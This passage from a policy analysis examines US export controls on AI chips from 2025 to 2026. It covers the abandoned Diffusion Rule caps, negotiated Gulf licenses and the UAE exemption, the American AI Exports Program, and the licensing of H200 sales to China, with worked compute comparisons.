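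BIS set the caps in total processing performance, so a faster chip used up more of the allowance. Using SemiAnalysis's figures, Harithas converted a country's allocation of about 50,000 H100s into about 22,000 B200s, or 13,200 of the GB300s expected later in 2025. Assuming that chip performance would keep doubling every 1.9 years, he estimated that the same allocation would cover about 6,400 chips of the 2027 generation.

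The falling chip counts overstate the problem, because 6,400 of the later chips would do as much work as 50,000 H100s. A middle-tier country's allocation would have stayed at the equivalent of 49,900 H100s. Meanwhile, BIS let the ceiling for a single validated company rise from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027, to allow for the growth it expected in the largest clusters. The country's allocation was larger than that ceiling at the start of 2025 but would have been only 16 percent of it by 2027.

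Harithas wanted BIS to revise the thresholds every year. Anthropic saw the widening gap as the main advantage of the controls, and predicted that by 2027 countries limited to older, export-compliant chips could pay ten times as much to train a model. That argument applies to China, which could buy only weaker chips, but not to the middle tier, where buyers could order the newest chips and were limited only in quantity.

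### The case for keeping the rule

Supporters' main argument was that chips were being diverted to China. Anthropic argued that Chinese companies kept setting up shell companies in third countries faster than American officials could find them, so only a worldwide license requirement would stop the diversion. One of its examples was a South Korean company that had sent 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million to China between 2020 and 2023. That is about $226 a chip, and an H100 cost about $25,000, so these were clearly not AI chips of the kind the rule covered.

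In the other, much more serious example, Singaporean prosecutors alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers, which Anthropic described as a scheme to supply DeepSeek with Nvidia chips. At $25,000 each, that sum would buy at most 15,600 H100s, about nine times the 1,700 that one buyer could order without a license under the Diffusion Rule. To get that many, a smuggler would have needed a license or about ten buyers. Anthropic asked BIS to lower the limit because, as its *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) warned, people could make repeated purchases just below it.

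Harithas gives a reason to cap whole countries as well as check individual buyers. BIS could not follow every chip, so it tried to reduce the surplus compute worldwide that could be sent on to China. This is plausible, since a country short of chips has fewer to resell. However, a country cap also restricts every honest buyer there, which a licensing system that caught smugglers directly would not do.

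Another argument for limits concerned where companies would train the most powerful models. Anthropic expected governments abroad to offer American developers hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and energy to build on their territory. It warned that without limits, the United States could depend on foreign data centers within three to five years. It compared this with solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, which American companies first developed and Chinese companies now dominate. After the rule was abandoned, Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the secretaries of state and commerce asking that the replacement still encourage companies to keep most of the compute for training frontier models in the United States.

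Supporters also valued the bargaining power the rule gave the United States. Anthropic argued that while chips were scarce, a country that wanted a great deal of compute would have to invest in American infrastructure and comply with American controls. Harithas describes how this would work in Malaysia. A developer borrows billions to build a data center for the newest chips and must start repaying the loan whether or not its racks are full. It cannot wait months for national validation, so it leases the building to an American cloud company that already has universal status. Customers then build their software around the cloud company's systems, which makes moving to Huawei later expensive.

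But Harithas doubted that the arrangement would last. It depended on compliance costing less than switching, on other chips remaining too inefficient, and on China progressing more slowly than Washington expected. He thought richer middle-tier countries might eventually pool their money to develop modest chips for particular industries, which would make them less dependent on the United States and China. So the rule could have given middle-tier countries a new reason to join the chip race, which most of them had not been part of.

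### Would buyers have turned to Huawei?

The companies' main political argument was that customers who could not buy American chips would buy Chinese ones. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, said the rule "would only weaken America's global competitiveness", and Goujon and colleagues list an opening for Huawei among Nvidia's concerns. Glueck predicted "massive artificial demand" for Chinese products and argued that buyers could make up for weaker chips by installing more of them. Smith compared the danger to the spread of Chinese 5G equipment a decade earlier (Combs, 2025) and wrote that Beijing was already using the rule to tell other countries that they could not rely on the United States (Semafor, 2025).

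In early 2025, Huawei had little to deliver to countries that might have turned to it for AI chips. Goujon and colleagues found that Huawei had been building data centers abroad, particularly in the Middle East and North Africa, but that none had the hardware for AI. Harithas put the Ascend 910B, which he called Huawei's most advanced AI chip, at between an eighth and a little under a fifth of the speed of Nvidia's best. He also cited a count by the research group Epoch AI, in which two of the 263 AI models whose hardware was known used Ascend chips. Even Chinese developers preferred Nvidia chips when they could get them.

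Production was the other limit. SemiAnalysis projected that China would make 1.8 million Ascend chips by the end of 2025, against 14.3 million faster ones for American laboratories and cloud companies. Anthropic lists a newer Ascend, the 910C, at 780 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. On that figure, a country that wanted the equivalent of its American allocation from Huawei would need

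49,900 × 989.5 ÷ 780 ≈ 63,300 chips,

or about 3.5 percent of the projected output. China could have supplied a few countries that mattered to it, at some cost to its own developers. Supplying 150 would have taken more than five times everything it made. The 5G comparison is therefore weak for 2025, because Huawei entered that market with equipment it could deliver in quantity.

The length of the shortage was less certain. Goujon and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* report that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had raised the share of its Ascend chips that work, known as the yield, from 20 to 40 percent within a year. Anthropic wrote two months later that the yield on the 910B had stayed at 20 percent since 2020. If the newspaper was right, Glueck's warning would have become more serious each year the caps stayed in place.

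Chinese models were much easier to adopt than Chinese chips. DeepSeek released its R1 model a week after BIS announced the Diffusion Rule, with weights that anyone could download, and Harithas expected middle-tier developers to build on such models as a way around American limits. Foreign developers adopted R1 quickly, but it was also cheap and good, so their interest is weak evidence of the caps' effect. Even India, one of the countries the caps would have hurt most, restricted use of the DeepSeek app in government agencies.

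Goujon and colleagues suggested watching for a sharp rise in Chinese investment in middle-tier data centers. This would have been a good test if BIS had enforced the caps. Once BIS dropped them, middle-tier buyers no longer faced a quota, so any later order for Huawei processors must have had another cause, such as price, politics or fear of the next American rule. A lack of orders would not show that buyers would have stayed with American chips under the caps. Researchers can observe how governments and companies responded to the announcement of a quota, including what they threatened to do. It remains unknown whether buyers short of chips would have gone to China, or whether the caps would have reduced smuggling.

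### Eighteen months on the books

BIS issued two versions of a press release on rescinding the rule. In a document dated May 12, 2025, it said it was "initiating" a rescission, and on a web page dated May 13, it said it was "announcing" one. The rule remained legally in place. The law firm Reed Smith (2025) reported that Under Secretary Kessler, who heads the agency, had told BIS staff not to enforce the rule and that a formal notice would follow.

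The stated reasons closely matched the industry's objections. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risk. It also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised "a much simpler rule", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. At the same time, it issued new guidance on keeping chips and AI training away from China, so it kept the aim of preventing diversion but gave up the caps.

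In February 2025, Harithas thought the new administration would probably keep and expand the rule, since it gave Washington a way to press other countries to take its side. Goujon and colleagues, writing the same month, expected a simpler version that left room for individual deals. Their forecast was closer, because the administration went on to negotiate access country by country, beginning in the Gulf.

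Formal repeal took another year and a half. Commerce acknowledged that the caps would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished a new rulemaking, and they were still there in early 2026. Senator Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the press release was a rule that Congress had a right to review. GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026) that the policy of non-enforcement was such a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. It also found that the planned rescission was not open to review because it was not yet final. The decision did not oblige BIS to start enforcing the caps.

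The promised replacement had meanwhile stalled. BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House budget office on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). An earlier official agenda said the project would rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and add a more streamlined framework, which suggests that BIS first meant to keep some of the rule.

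BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, which it said had "never been enforced", in a new rule restricting remote access to American chips. BIS (2026) announced the restrictions on November 15 in a press release that did not mention the Diffusion Rule, and the new rule took effect on November 19. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the provisions removed: the worldwide license requirement, the exceptions for first-tier buyers and small orders, the validated end user program for data centers, and the control on model weights. BIS did not return entirely to its position before January 2025. Citing diversion, it added a license requirement for chips going to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

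## Access by negotiation: the Gulf agreements and the 2026 draft licensing plan

When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, most of the middle tier went back to having no license requirement. A company in Poland or India could again order as many AI chips as it could pay for. BIS still required licenses for about 40 destinations, most of them on older lists of countries that concerned the US government for other reasons, such as missile proliferation. These included the Gulf states, which also had the capital and energy to build very large data centers, so the administration made its first big agreements there.

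Under Secretary Kessler said the promised replacement rule would share AI with "trusted foreign countries", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The administration did not say which countries it trusted or how a country could qualify. In practice, it settled the terms with one government at a time.

### What Washington announced in the Gulf

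President Trump was touring the Gulf the week BIS abandoned the tiers. The agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) included plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and American help in importing 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Egan. The Saudi agreement was a set of deals between companies, with over $80 billion in cross-border AI investment.

If the UAE's 500,000 chips a year were all B200s, one year's imports would be almost 23 times what the Diffusion Rule let BIS license to a middle-tier country over three years. That volume roughly fits the campus, which could run about 2.1 million chips, or a little over four years of imports, on the same power assumptions as for the Jamnagar campus in India.

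The Gulf agreements were not licenses, and Egan noted in July 2025 that the two sides were still working out the details, including the security measures. She supported the partnerships but wanted safeguards to keep the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in compute. She warned that countries with plenty of money and energy and few planning restrictions could build faster than American companies could at home.

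### From announcements to licenses

The first large approvals for Gulf companies were much smaller than the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The GB300, a later chip in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has about 3.8 times the total processing performance of an H100 by the conversion Harithas used for the country allocations, so each company could buy the equivalent of about 132,000 H100s. That was more than two and a half times a whole country's allocation under the Diffusion Rule, but 35,000 chips was only 7 percent of the number the UAE hoped to import each year.

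The department also used the licenses to bring investment to the United States. The licenses for the American chip companies Nvidia and Cerebras to supply the UAE required the country to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. A later article, Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, extends this condition to Saudi Arabia, so the Saudi term is less certain than the Emirati one. The International Trade Administration's *Press Releases* list $20 billion in other commercial deals with Saudi Arabia in November 2025.

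Licensing approvals for American companies planning data centers in the UAE, including Microsoft and OpenAI, could also take months and often came late, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips*.

### The UAE's special status

In July 2026 BIS exempted the most important buyers in the UAE from licensing altogether. It published the terms in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). BIS kept the license requirement for AI chips going to the country but made exceptions for three kinds of buyer:

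- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its affiliate Core42, until April 6, 2027.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

The exception applies only if the final recipient and every end user of the chips are on the approved list. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS considers each applicant's compliance record and American security interests. It also promised to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

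To keep their status after April 2027, G42 and Core42 must either become "U.S. companies" or apply like anyone else. The Hindustan Times reported that Emirati officials have indicated American investors would own most of G42. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company now. A change of owner would give American courts and officials more power over G42, but the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi, and the risk of theft or of a local official demanding access would be much the same.

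The July rule set no limit on quantity and required no matching investment. It also had no equivalent to Supplement No. 10, the Diffusion Rule's long list of security duties for validated companies. The Diffusion Rule restricted the training of the largest models outside the first tier. The July rule gave G42, a possible competitor to American developers, access to more compute without such a restriction, although BIS's general controls on dangerous uses and users still apply.

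BIS justified the change on security grounds, saying that the UAE had become a regional leader in export controls and that an American export control officer was stationed there to help prevent diversion. It also cited the UAE's help in the war with Iran, and the Hindustan Times account suggests that this help was decisive. Emirati officials had sought better access since the last two years of the Biden administration. After the war began, they went directly to the White House and pointed to India, whose trade status improved after it became a Major Defense Partner of the United States in 2016. By then the UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles.

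No other state in the Middle East has this status, not even Israel or Saudi Arabia, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. Saudi Arabia announced its own AI partnership in the same month as the UAE but did not get similar terms.

The UAE's dealings with the president's family have drawn the sharpest criticism. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the family had recently started. Democrats called this a major conflict of interest, which the White House denies. The UAE has also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Nobody outside the talks can tell how much the war, the investment pledge and the private deal each contributed to the new status. Another government could not easily copy the UAE's route.

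### The American AI Exports Program

The administration also wanted to sell American AI to countries that had not negotiated anything. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which told the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Under it, groups of companies propose complete packages for sale abroad, and the government promotes the ones it selects. The department's request for public comments, in the Federal Register (2025), lists the five layers that a package must include:

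1. Hardware, such as chips and servers, with storage, cloud services and networking.
2. Systems for preparing and labeling data.
3. AI models.
4. Security measures for the models and systems.
5. Applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming.

Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS started with the buyer's country and calculated how much it could have, whereas the American AI Exports Program starts with a package to sell and asks companies to name a market. Each consortium of companies had to choose at least one target country or region, identify its foreign competitors there and explain why a sale would serve the national interest. A proposal was stronger if American help could persuade a buyer to choose American technology over Chinese, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*. Foreign companies could take part unless they were from China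 or under Chinese ownership or control. The Commerce Department presumed that a package had enough American content if at least 51 percent of its hardware, by value, came from the United States.

A selected consortium gets help from American diplomats, faster review of its export licenses and referrals for federal financing. The order mentions loans, equity investment and political risk insurance. These are valuable to a buyer choosing between American and Chinese suppliers partly on credit terms, which chip quotas don't address. Consortia must still comply with export controls, and BIS can deny their license applications.

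Companies had submitted 78 applications by the time the first call closed, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel, an assistant secretary of commerce, said this was three times what his department had expected. Officials also warned that they had too few staff for the growing work of commercial diplomacy, the news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

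In November 2026 the department chose 33 consortia under 19 lead companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). It had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). Diplomats now offer the packages to foreign governments and companies from a "menu", according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). From November 30, companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering all five layers.

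After 16 months the program had a catalogue of selected companies but still faced the harder work of finding buyers. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to treat the program as economic statecraft and not simply approve deals that industry would make anyway. Salesforce, for example, was already supporting government work in more than 30 countries when the department selected it, so its later foreign sales will be weak evidence of the program's effect. Better evidence would be a sale in a country where a Chinese bid was ahead until American financing arrived.

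### The draft of March 2026

The short-lived "AI Action Plan Implementation" draft was the Commerce Department's attempt at a general rule for large chip sales. The press reported its terms in early March 2026. It sorted orders by size, in GB300s or their equivalent:

- Orders of up to 1,000 chips would get quick approval.
- Above 1,000, the buyer would need prior authorization from the Commerce Department before the seller could apply for a license. It would also have to disclose its business activities and might have to accept inspections by American officials.
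- From 200,000 chips under one operator in one country, the buyer's government would have to negotiate security assurances with the United States, and the operator would have to invest in American AI infrastructure.

The department confirmed only part of this, saying that officials were discussing how to formalize the approach of its "historic Middle East agreements". It denied that it was bringing back the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous".

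Tom's Hardware thought some of the new terms would be even more burdensome than the old ones, which was true for close allies. A German company had no cap under the Diffusion Rule and needed no license for a data center at home, but under the draft it would have needed prior authorization for 1,001 chips. The European Commission would probably have objected, since in May 2025 it had welcomed the end of the tiers and said that EU countries should be able to buy American chips without limits.

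Middle-tier countries had less to object to in the reported draft than in the Diffusion Rule. The draft set no ceiling for a whole country. Quick approval covered the equivalent of about 3,800 H100s, over twice what a middle-tier buyer could receive in a year without a license under the rule. A company had to involve its government only at the top threshold, the equivalent of about 756,000 H100s, which was more than double the highest ceiling that BIS had planned for any national validated end user.

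Buyers could also have avoided the draft's heaviest terms by splitting purchases between companies. Two operators with 199,000 chips each would have stayed below the 200,000-chip threshold at which a buyer would have had to invest in the United States. BIS could have counted related companies together, as it had done in the Diffusion Rule, but unrelated companies could still have shared a site.

The department gave no explanation when it withdrew the draft later that month. According to Tom's Hardware, an official told Reuters that the draft had never gone beyond an early stage. Tom's Hardware suspected that the government was divided over how to balance security against American influence in the AI market. BIS did not revive the size bands in its November 2026 rule, which, according to Legal 500, singled out both data centers serving Chinese companies and a few countries with a high risk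 of diversion.

### One order of 50,000 chips

Suppose a buyer wants 50,000 GB300s for one data center. At about 59,850 TPP each, they come to

50,000 × 59,850 ≈ 2.99 billion TPP,

or about 189,000 H100s.

Under the Diffusion Rule, an Emirati company would have needed almost four times the UAE's entire country allocation to fill the order. Even the doubled allocation for governments that gave assurances would have been too small, so the company would have needed national validated status and would have received its chips in stages. The ceilings allowed about 31,700 GB300s by the end of March 2026, 44,900 by the end of June, and the full order from July. Because of the 7 percent limit, an American cloud company with universal status could have delivered sooner only if it owned the equivalent of at least 714,000 GB300s worldwide.

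To buy 50,000 of the chips under the Gulf licenses of late 2025, G42 would have had to return to the Commerce Department after the first 35,000. Since July 2026 it has been able to order all 50,000 without a license, at least until April 2027. An Emirati company that is not on the approved list still needs to get a license or be added to the list.

| Terms | Permission for 50,000 GB300s | Earliest full delivery | Investment in the United States |
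|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, German company at home | Signed certificate | At once | None |
| Diffusion Rule, Emirati company | National validated status | July 2026 | None |
| Gulf licenses of November 2025 | License, up to 35,000 per company | After a further license | A dollar for every dollar spent at home |
| UAE since July 2026, approved buyer | None | At once | None in the rule |
| March 2026 draft, any country outside the embargo | Prior authorization, then a license | After both approvals | None below 200,000 chips |

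The draft's terms would have been easier for this buyer than those of the Gulf licenses that inspired it. The UAE had to match its spending even on purchases far below 200,000 chips, whereas the draft reserved that condition for the largest projects.

### Published caps against private bargains

A middle-tier buyer in early 2025 could look up its ceiling for every quarter until the end of 2027. G42 had no such schedule when the UAE made its agreement in May 2025. It could not have known that it would get a license for 35,000 chips that November and an exemption the following summer, or that a war would help. But BIS abandoned the published schedule four months after announcing it, so a cap helps a buyer plan only if the buyer expects the next administration to keep it.

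Published caps treat countries more equally than bargaining does. Every middle-tier government had the same allocation and knew what its neighbors could get. Under bargaining, terms depend on what a country can offer. The UAE had money to invest, bases and aircraft near Iran, and a company that American investors might want to own. A poorer country with an equally good record of protecting technology has much less to offer, and if it needs a license, it has to wait.

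Washington has gained more from bargaining than it could have from the caps. The Diffusion Rule offered a doubled allocation in return for security assurances, while the Gulf talks produced investment in American data centers and a possible change in the ownership of the UAE's main AI company. But some of these gains have nothing to do with chip security. A government that grants access to chips as a reward for military support has a reason to overlook weak safeguards against diversion, because a refusal would offend an ally. Even before the exemption, critics who favored a harder line on China argued that chip exports to the UAE could hurt the United States in the AI race.

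In a negotiated deal, the seller also loses leverage once it has delivered. The nine-month limit on G42's exemption preserves some of that leverage, since the company must change its ownership or ask for another exemption. The American companies on the list have no such deadline.

Dollar-for-dollar matching doubles the capital a buyer needs, but the buyer owns what it builds in the United States and can earn a return on it. The cost is therefore lower than Tom's Hardware suggested when it wrote that matching would make American hardware twice as expensive. If a $4 billion project in Abu Dhabi requires another $4 billion in American data centers, and these earn two percentage points less than the buyer's best alternative, the condition costs $80 million a year. For a fund that already planned to invest heavily in the United States, it may cost almost nothing. A company that had to borrow the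 second $4 billion, or could not borrow it, would find the condition much harder to meet, so matching favors rich states and the largest firms.

Buyers must also consider whether the terms will change after they have built their data centers. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change* argued that high prices and shifting rules give customers a reason to look for alternatives to Nvidia, though it acknowledged that anyone training new models had no clear substitute. Buyers are therefore likely to accept the terms for now and invest in other suppliers for later, so a seller with strong leverage can still help create its own competitors.

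The UAE's exemption had a weak legal basis at first. BIS changed its regulations only for a less advanced class of chips, as Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) pointed out. For the most powerful chips, approved buyers had only BIS's statement that it would not enforce the license requirement against them. In November 2026 BIS kept the exemption when it rewrote the surrounding rules, and it told other Emirati buyers to expect license approval.

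Malaysia, Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand had never needed to bargain for AI chips, which they had been free to import since BIS abandoned the caps, but in November they became subject to licensing. BIS also created a procedure for adding more countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A government that still has free access therefore has reason to build good relations with Washington, and perhaps to stock up on chips, before it needs a license.

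## Selling China older chips: the H20 and the H200

The Diffusion Rule left China under a presumption of denial, and the Gulf agreements gave it no access. But in 2025 the Trump administration began offering Chinese companies American AI chips that were slower or older than the best. These offers are the closest thing to a direct test of giving a rival limited access. The administration offered the weak H20 that summer and the much faster H200 in December. Both times, the Chinese government kept most of the chips out.

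### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after earlier controls stopped it from selling them faster chips. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license for the H20 as well, and Nvidia disclosed a $5.5 billion charge linked to the new requirement. China had brought in at least a fifth of the company's data center revenue, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026).

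The administration reversed itself within months, saying in July that it would grant the licenses. In August President Trump said Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Nvidia promised Chinese customers about 700,000 of the chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. Chinese officials then told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, citing security concerns. Earlier reports had suggested that the United States was adding trackers to AI hardware bound for China. Nvidia stopped making the H20, and finished silicon sat unused at Amkor, the American company that packages it.

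China lost little computing power from the refusal. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) put the H200 at roughly six times the power of the H20, so the 700,000 chips would have equaled about 117,000 H200s. By the same ratio, an H20 had about a fifth of the published 16-bit speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C. The H20's fast memory made it useful for running trained models, but Huawei's chips could do some of that work.

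### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025, after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials in Washington seem to have concluded that a complete ban was speeding up China's move to its own chips, and that H200 sales could slow that move while Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits. Under Secretary Kessler said in January that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the change for months.

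BIS put the policy into regulation on January 15, 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if they were already on sale in the United States. The H200 is well under both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS named, has a TPP of about 20,900, which is probably why BIS set the TPP limit there. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 is far above that limit, with a TPP of about 36,000.

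The change covered only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for the other embargoed countries, for shipments to China from other countries, and for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Alibaba therefore had a better chance of getting a license for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

To get case-by-case review, a seller had to certify a list of things about the chips and the buyer:

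- The sale would not delay any American customer's order, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- The chips were not for military, intelligence or weapons work, and the buyer would keep such users from renting them.
- The seller had given BIS a list of intended remote users located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
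- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States would test each shipment there before export. It could test a sample of the chips, and it could have no financial stake in the sale.
- The seller had described the physical security at the buyer's site.

BIS asked much less of these buyers than of validated companies in the middle tier, which had a long list of security duties. It did not specify how secure a Chinese data center had to be. It said it would routinely confirm the certificates by whatever methods it thought appropriate, but it did not include a right to inspect the buyer's site.

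Under one condition, a buyer that rented out computing power needed BIS's approval to transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to any user not named in the license application. Read literally, this would stop a cloud company such as Alibaba from publishing a model it had trained on H200s. The rule does not mention open models, so BIS may not have intended this.

The protection also depended on how carefully officials reviewed each case. Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. If that account is right, officials had less time to check sellers' claims than a reader of the rule would expect.

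### The 50 percent ceiling

Sellers also had to show that China and Macau together would get no more than half as much of a chip as American customers had received. BIS measured both amounts in TPP, starting from the chip's first commercial shipments in the United States. For a single model of chip the TPP is the same on both sides, so the condition reduces to a count:

chips exported to China and Macau ≤ ½ × chips shipped to US customers since launch.

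Nvidia has to tell BIS how many H200s it has shipped in the United States, but it does not publish the number. The Commerce Department reportedly cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or 750,000 in all. For Nvidia to fill all of those orders within the ceiling of half its US shipments, American customers would need to have received at least 1.5 million.

The 750,000 H200 chips that the department cleared for China, a rival, have about 15 times the processing power of India's country allocation under the Diffusion Rule. However, the H200 is an older chip, and India could have ordered the newest ones.

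The rule caps sales of each chip to China at half of that chip's American sales, so the cap stops rising once American customers have all moved to newer chips. Nvidia's H200 sales to China would not count against AMD's cap for the MI325X. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, could not qualify because it would have no American sales.

BIS said it wanted to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding American ones. The ceiling would help, since American companies also buy Blackwell and Rubin chips that China cannot buy. But the ceiling depends on American purchases, like the Diffusion Rule's ratios for cloud companies. If American companies bought another 200,000 H200s, the Chinese maximum would rise by 100,000, regardless of how Chinese laboratories were using the chips they had.

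### The 25 percent tariff

The day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of chips in two narrow performance bands (Mondaq, 2026). The first band, 14,000 to 17,500 TPP with 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, includes the H200. The second, 20,800 to 21,100 TPP with 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes per second, includes the MI325X. Trump exempted chips for large American data centers, startups, research, repairs and several other domestic uses, so in practice the tariff applies mainly to chips passing through the United States on their way abroad.

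The arrangement looks roundabout because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and BIS would consider licenses only for chips exported from the United States. Nvidia therefore had to bring the chips into the country for testing, and the government could collect its money as an import duty. The duty would be at most about $600 million on the $2.4 billion of sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter to October 25, 2026.

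The requirement that the chips pass through the United States first also worried Chinese officials, who feared the chips might have hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The American testing meant to reassure Congress could therefore make the chips less attractive to Beijing.

### From licenses to deliveries

The Chinese government began planning its own limits within days of Trump's announcement. Officials from the planning agency and the industry ministry asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed and what for. According to Reuters, one proposal would have made companies buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with each H200. Nvidia hoped to deliver the first 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February 2026.

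It missed that date. In March Huang said that Nvidia had orders from China and clearance from both governments, and was restarting production. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said that only a small number of chips had approval and that no revenue had come in. In May about ten Chinese companies had American permission, but Nvidia had still delivered nothing. Engadget reported that the buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government.

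In July Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training models. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a report that approvals could total fewer than 200,000 chips, and that the government wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for running finished models. That month a US official called shipments so far minimal.

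ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, under import licenses that the Chinese government considered case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's American allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland. This may help explain why so many chips ended up in Hong Kong, which is not part of the mainland.

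By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment, two people told Reuters. The table compares the reported quantities with the 49,900 H100s that the Diffusion Rule allocated to each middle-tier country for 2025 to 2027.

| Stage | H200s | Multiple of a middle-tier country's allocation |
|---|---:|---:|
| US permission, about ten companies | up to 750,000 | up to 15 |
| Held in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 | 12 |
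| Chinese approvals, as reported in July 2026 | under 200,000 | 4 at most |
| Received by each of several internet companies | about 10,000 | 0.2 |

Nvidia's accounts fit the smaller figures better. Its $2.4 billion of sales would equal 96,000 H200s at $25,000 each, roughly the price of an H100. Financial Express cautions that the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper-generation chips, so the number of H200s could be lower. The Hong Kong stockpile would be worth about $15 billion at the same price. Nvidia had probably not yet booked most of those chips as sales, or the two sources overestimated the stock.

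At full published speed, the permitted 75,000 H200s would take about 16 days to perform 10^26 training operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlled weights. The 10,000 that several companies received would take almost four months.

Nvidia stopped the shipments in November. Huang had resigned on November 12 during a board investigation into his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese firms. Five days later Kress, by then interim chief executive, told analysts that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China, but gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused the chips before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Chinese companies therefore lost fewer chips to the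 halt than the number of licenses suggests.

The American offer stayed open. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, IBTimes Australia's *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not expect the policy to change. He said China was ordering few H200s because it was building its own chips, according to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal's *貝森特：Nvidia晶片Ｈ200賣中國的政策不變*.

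That explanation fits the Chinese government better than Chinese companies. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, triple the price a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, which buyers would not pay if they could easily replace the H200.

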